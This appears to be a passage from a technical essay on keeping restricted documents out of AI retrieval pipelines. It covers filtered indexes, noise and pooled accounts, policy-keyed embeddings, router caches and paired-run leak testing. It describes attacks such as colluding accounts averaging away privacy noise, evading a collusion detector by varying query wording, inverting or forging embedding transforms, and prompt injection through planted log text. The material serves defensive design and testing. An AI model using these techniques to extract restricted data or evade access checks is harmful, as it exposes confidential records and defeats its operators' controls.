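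A shared index can also return different permitted documents depending on what is hidden. Han and colleagues tested requests unlike anything the role could read, which are the kind someone looking for hidden files would send. A single filtered index found 90% to 93% of the correct results, while VEDA found at least 99%.

An operator who wants noninterference can keep the blocks separate. Each document then needs only one copy, even if its label lists several roles, and each role searches all the blocks it may read. Sorting the PostgreSQL index by clinic applied the same principle to records with a single owner. But one request may have to search many small blocks.

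Permission changes are harder to handle. If HR restricts a file, the file has to move to another block, and Han and colleagues leave such continuous updating to future work. Marking the old vector as deleted is not enough. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which vectors marked this way stayed in the index until someone rebuilt it, and an attacker with access to the stored index could still turn them back into text.

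### Word statistics from public text

For keyword search, Wang and colleagues proposed taking document frequencies from a public collection of text instead of the shared index. They preferred this to their other countermeasure because it was easier to scale and deploy.

With public statistics, the weights of "Henderson" and "severance" stay the same whatever HR writes, so hidden files can no longer reverse the order of two client files. The number of documents and their average length must also be fixed. Autocomplete needs a further change because it looks up words in the index's own vocabulary.

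Search quality suffers when a firm's language differs from the public text used to set word weights. Suppose 900 of a consulting firm's 1,000 documents contain the word "engagement". Its weight is about 0.11 when computed from the firm's own index, but 6.9 when computed from public text in which one document in a thousand contains it. The word then counts as highly informative in searches, even though most of the firm's documents contain it. A project's code name may not appear in public text, so the developer has to choose a weight for it.

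Counting words separately for each role avoids these errors and still satisfies the definition. It also takes less work than it sounds if the documents are already in blocks with identical labels, because the software can store one set of counts per block and add up the counts for the blocks that a role may read.

### Noise and pooled accounts

Another approach leaves the hidden documents in the calculation and blurs their effect with random noise. Differential privacy gives this a precise meaning. For any two collections D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible responses,

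Pr[R(q, r, D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(q, r, D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are both zero, each response has the same probability with or without a given document, as noninterference requires. When ε = 1 and δ is tiny, one document can make a response at most about 2.7 times as likely.

The system has to add noise to the scores before it selects the top results. If it adds the noise afterward, the selection still depends on the exact scores.

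Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, shows that a limit per account is weaker than it looks. Each query gets fresh noise, so people who pool their results can average much of it away. If k accounts search the same index and each has a limit of ε, their joint limit is roughly

√k × ε

Ten accounts with ε = 1 each have a joint limit of 3.16, and fifty have 7.07. The factor of 2.7 for one account grows to about 24 for ten and about 1,200 for fifty. This matters because one employee may be able to start ten agents, each with its own account. To keep the joint limit at 1 for ten accounts, the operator has to lower each account's limit to 0.32, which takes about three times as much noise.

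For 10,000 queries per account and ε = 1, Burnat's formula already gives noise with a standard deviation of about 3,600. The scores in that test differ by at most 1, so the noise would make the ranking useless.

In a test on a million passages, users who saw only the top five results learned almost nothing about whether a particular passage was in the collection. Their attack distinguished collections with the passage from those without it at a rate of 0.500 with one account and 0.539 with twenty, where 0.5 is chance. The rate for an attack on the noisy scores rose from 0.508 to 0.582. But by the same formula, the noise was about 29, while the scores of the planted passage and its substitute differed by 0.133. That much noise makes the ranking almost arbitrary, so the result is weak evidence about a search engine that people would want to use.

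An outside auditor can use cryptographic proofs to verify that an operator adds the promised noise. Burnat estimates that each proof would take nine seconds to produce for an index of 100,000 documents, and suggests checking a sample of about 1,400 queries. The audit also needs an upper limit on the number of cooperating accounts. Its detector flags accounts that send similar queries, so a group that varies its wording can avoid detection.

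Noise can still help hide details of documents within an index that many people may search. But leaving HR files out of the calculation is a stronger way to keep them out of a sales agent's results than adding noise, and it is more accurate.

### Access rules inside the embeddings

Some researchers have tried to build the access rule into the vectors, so that a search under one policy finds only documents with that policy. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), Nouyep, Puys and Salva tested three published methods and a combination of two of them. In these designs, a trusted server transforms each vector with a secret key before storing it in a database that the company does not fully trust. The server also transforms each request with the key for the requester's policy.

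One method adds an extra component of length M to every vector, in a direction reserved for that vector's policy. The similarity of two original vectors lies between −1 and 1. If a request and a document share a policy, the extra components add M² to that similarity, so the score is at least M² − 1. Otherwise they add nothing, and the score is at most 1. When M² is greater than 2, every document with the request's policy therefore ranks above every document with a different one.

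In the experiments, every query without protection returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of all results were forbidden. With any of the methods, no results were forbidden, and the share of relevant documents found rose from 28% to 44%, the same as with an ordinary filter before ranking.

Ranking forbidden documents last does not exclude them, however. If the sales department may read only six files and its agent asks for ten results, the last four come from other departments. The experiments could not show this, because each policy had 400 documents and each search returned ten. A system that uses this method still needs a label check at the end.

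The methods also failed to keep the vectors confidential. Nouyep and colleagues assumed an attacker who had some original vectors and their transformed versions. With 200 to 400 such pairs, the attacker could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the original search results. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could forge requests under a policy they had no right to use. Combining two methods did not make either attack substantially harder.

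That attacker is strong, since getting the pairs requires help from the database provider. But the provider can learn which documents share a policy without any pairs. Each policy's key leaves its own pattern in the stored vectors, so a standard clustering program sorted them by policy almost perfectly. In an unprotected index, the same program did no better than chance.

Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the keys regularly and having a trusted server authenticate each request before it reaches the database. The geometry would then no longer be the only thing that enforces access, and a label filter on that server would isolate the documents just as well.

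### Mouzouni's three mitigations

Mouzouni offers three mitigations: keyword rules as a fallback, cached classifications and small specialised models. These only change how often or how predictably the router errs, so none of them alone resolves the tension between probabilistic routing and access guarantees. Setting the permitted set before the router runs resolves it for both delivery safety and noninterference.

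The three measures then become ordinary choices about quality, speed and cost. For example, cached classifications go stale as the documents change, and specialised models need training data and maintenance.

Even then, two of the measures, the specialised router and the cache, can bring restricted material back in. A specialised router learns from past requests. If these include HR's requests, the router may associate an employee's name with disciplinary cases, which can affect how it routes a sales request containing that name. F would then depend on something outside D|r. Developers can avoid this by training only on requests that every user of the router may see, but this leaves them with fewer examples.

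### Why a shared cache is a channel

Suppose the router stores each classification and reuses it for anyone who sends the same request. HR, which may see every domain, asks about "Henderson redundancies", and the router stores the classification "HR". When a sales agent sends the same request, the router reuses that classification. The HR domain isn't on the sales agent's permitted list, so the agent receives nothing. If HR had never asked, the model would have chosen among the sales agent's three permitted domains and probably found the client's email.

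Goguen and Meseguer define noninterference to mean that deleting one group's commands doesn't change what others see. Here, deleting one HR request changes the sales agent's response, so the cache breaks noninterference even though it contains no documents.

The developer can fix the route by storing each classification under both the request and the exact list of domains the router could choose from, so HR and sales have separate entries. This also deals with part of the staleness Mouzouni warns about, because the router classifies a request again whenever the list or its descriptions change.

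Separate entries also reduce the timing leak from cached classifications, because a fast response then reveals only that someone with the same access has asked the same question. If users' questions must also be hidden from colleagues with the same access, each user needs a private cache, which will answer far fewer requests because a repeated question usually comes from a different user.

### Letting a model propose and fixed code decide

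The same division of labour works for database queries and for actions. Elastic describes a design for online shops in which the model never writes a query. If a customer asks for cheap chocolate with no peanuts, the model reduces the request to a short phrase. Fixed code compares the phrase with staff-written rules and builds the query from those that match, which set a price ceiling, select the chocolate category and exclude peanuts. The model is not given the structure of the database, so it cannot invent a field or reveal one.

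Elastic sells the software and gives no measurements. Its account is inconsistent about what happens when no rule matches. In one passage the system generates no query, and in another the request goes through to an ordinary search. The difference hardly matters for a shop's catalogue, but for company files the second version fails open unless the code adds the user's role to every query, regardless of which rules match. Elastic also claims that the design makes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, "structurally ineffective". This is true of instructions to write a forbidden query, but an attacker can still make the model pass on a misleading phrase.

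Ahmed ran a small independent test of a similar design. Two agents answered 21 questions from users with four roles, using synthetic data. One turned each question straight into a query. The other first checked permissions, identified the customer, validated the query and declined to answer if something was missing.

| | Direct agent | Staged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access violations | 7 | 0 |
| Confident wrong answers | 8 | 0 |
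| Correct outcomes, including correct refusals | 43% | 95% |
| Correct answers where both agents answered | 90% | 90% |

The staged agent answered no better than the direct one, and its advantage came from refusing when it should. Both agents received the same parsed intent, and answers took less than half a millisecond, too fast for a call to a language model. The experiment therefore shows how the fixed stages handle a given interpretation, but it doesn't test how the whole system handles a wrong one.

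*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the idea to actions such as editing files or sending email. The model proposes an action, and fixed code checks where the authority for each part of it comes from. For example, the code can accept the path of a failed file from an error log after validating it, but it can't accept the log as evidence that a manager approved the change, even if the log contains the word "approved". In 400 test runs with coding agents, the code let no unauthorised action through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. The other 169 runs (42%) are an upper limit on the work lost to the checks, since some may have failed for unrelated reasons.

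This method controls what an agent does, not what it reads, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim noninterference for the model itself. But a search request has the same kinds of parts. The model may supply the search words and choose a source from the permitted list, but only the session may set the role.

### Testing a whole pipeline with paired runs

The argument from D|r applies to a design, and the software may not follow it. A developer can test for this by running identical requests with and without the restricted documents:

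1. Build two collections that contain the same permitted documents. Give only one of them restricted documents.
2. Send both the same requests, in the same order and under the same role.
3. Record the units, their order, their scores, the length of the response, any message and the time.
4. Investigate every difference, since only the restricted documents can have caused it.

For example, if the client's email scores 2.96 in one run and 2.72 in the other, the word counts include hidden files. If a list has five results in one run and two in the other, the system filters too late.

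The restricted documents should share rare words with the requests and be close to them in meaning, so that they compete with the permitted ones. A few HR files on unrelated subjects would probably change nothing and make a leaky system look safe. The developer should also build the second collection from scratch instead of deleting files from the first, because deleted vectors can stay in the index.

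The test needs a control run that is certain to fail, such as one with access control switched off. Liu and colleagues describe a study of clinical notes in which the attack recovered almost nothing even from an unprotected system, so the attack's failure against the protected system was weak evidence that the protection worked.

Both runs have to go through the real connectors, because a test that supplies its own labels would miss a fault like the one in April. Recording what each step receives is also useful, since in the Engram audit another agent's notes reached the reranker without changing any result in the test. Changing one component is a reason to repeat the whole test. When Huang and colleagues replaced only the rule that selects private material, the amount that leaked through some agents' tools changed considerably.

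Delivery safety needs a separate test because paired runs can miss a wrong label. If a wrong label lets sales read an HR file, the developer may count that file as permitted and put it in both collections. To find the error, the developer has to compare the delivered units with the permissions in the source system.

### When the model's output varies

A language model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so a difference between paired runs does not always mean a leak. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) compared checking models for leaked text with prompts sent in batches and with prompts sent one at a time. In 342 of the 2,658 cases where a leak was found, only one method found it. When the researchers repeated the one-at-a-time run with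 the same inputs, order and hardware, they got identical outputs.

A developer who runs the model in-house can hold those conditions fixed, but customers of a commercial service usually can't, because the provider decides how to group their requests with other people's.

Developers can avoid most of the problem by comparing the model's inputs instead of its outputs. The developer records every prompt and answer in the first run. In the second run, the developer substitutes the recorded answer whenever the software sends the model an identical prompt. If all the prompts match, the model received no information about the restricted documents and cannot have passed any on. If a prompt differs, the developer has found the exact step where restricted material got in. Dates and request numbers in the prompts must be the same in both runs, or they will cause false alarms.

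Response times still vary, and a customer testing a closed product may not be able to see its prompts, so the tester has to repeat each request many times and compare how often each result occurs. Alternating between the two collections keeps a busy hour on the server from affecting only one of them. Comparing one collection with itself shows how much variation is normal.

This takes many runs. If a request comes back empty 20% of the time without the restricted documents and 25% of the time with them, a standard test needs about 1,100 runs on each collection to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 20% and 21%, it needs about 25,600. Checking many features also produces false alarms. With 100 requests, five features each and the usual 5% threshold, about 25 comparisons will look suspicious by chance, so the developer should repeat those with fresh runs before looking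 for a cause.

An agent that sends thousands of requests a day can collect more data than the developer did in testing, and may eventually detect a difference that the test missed. The developer should therefore verify directly that nothing restricted enters the search or the prompts, and reserve statistical tests for timing and for closed products.
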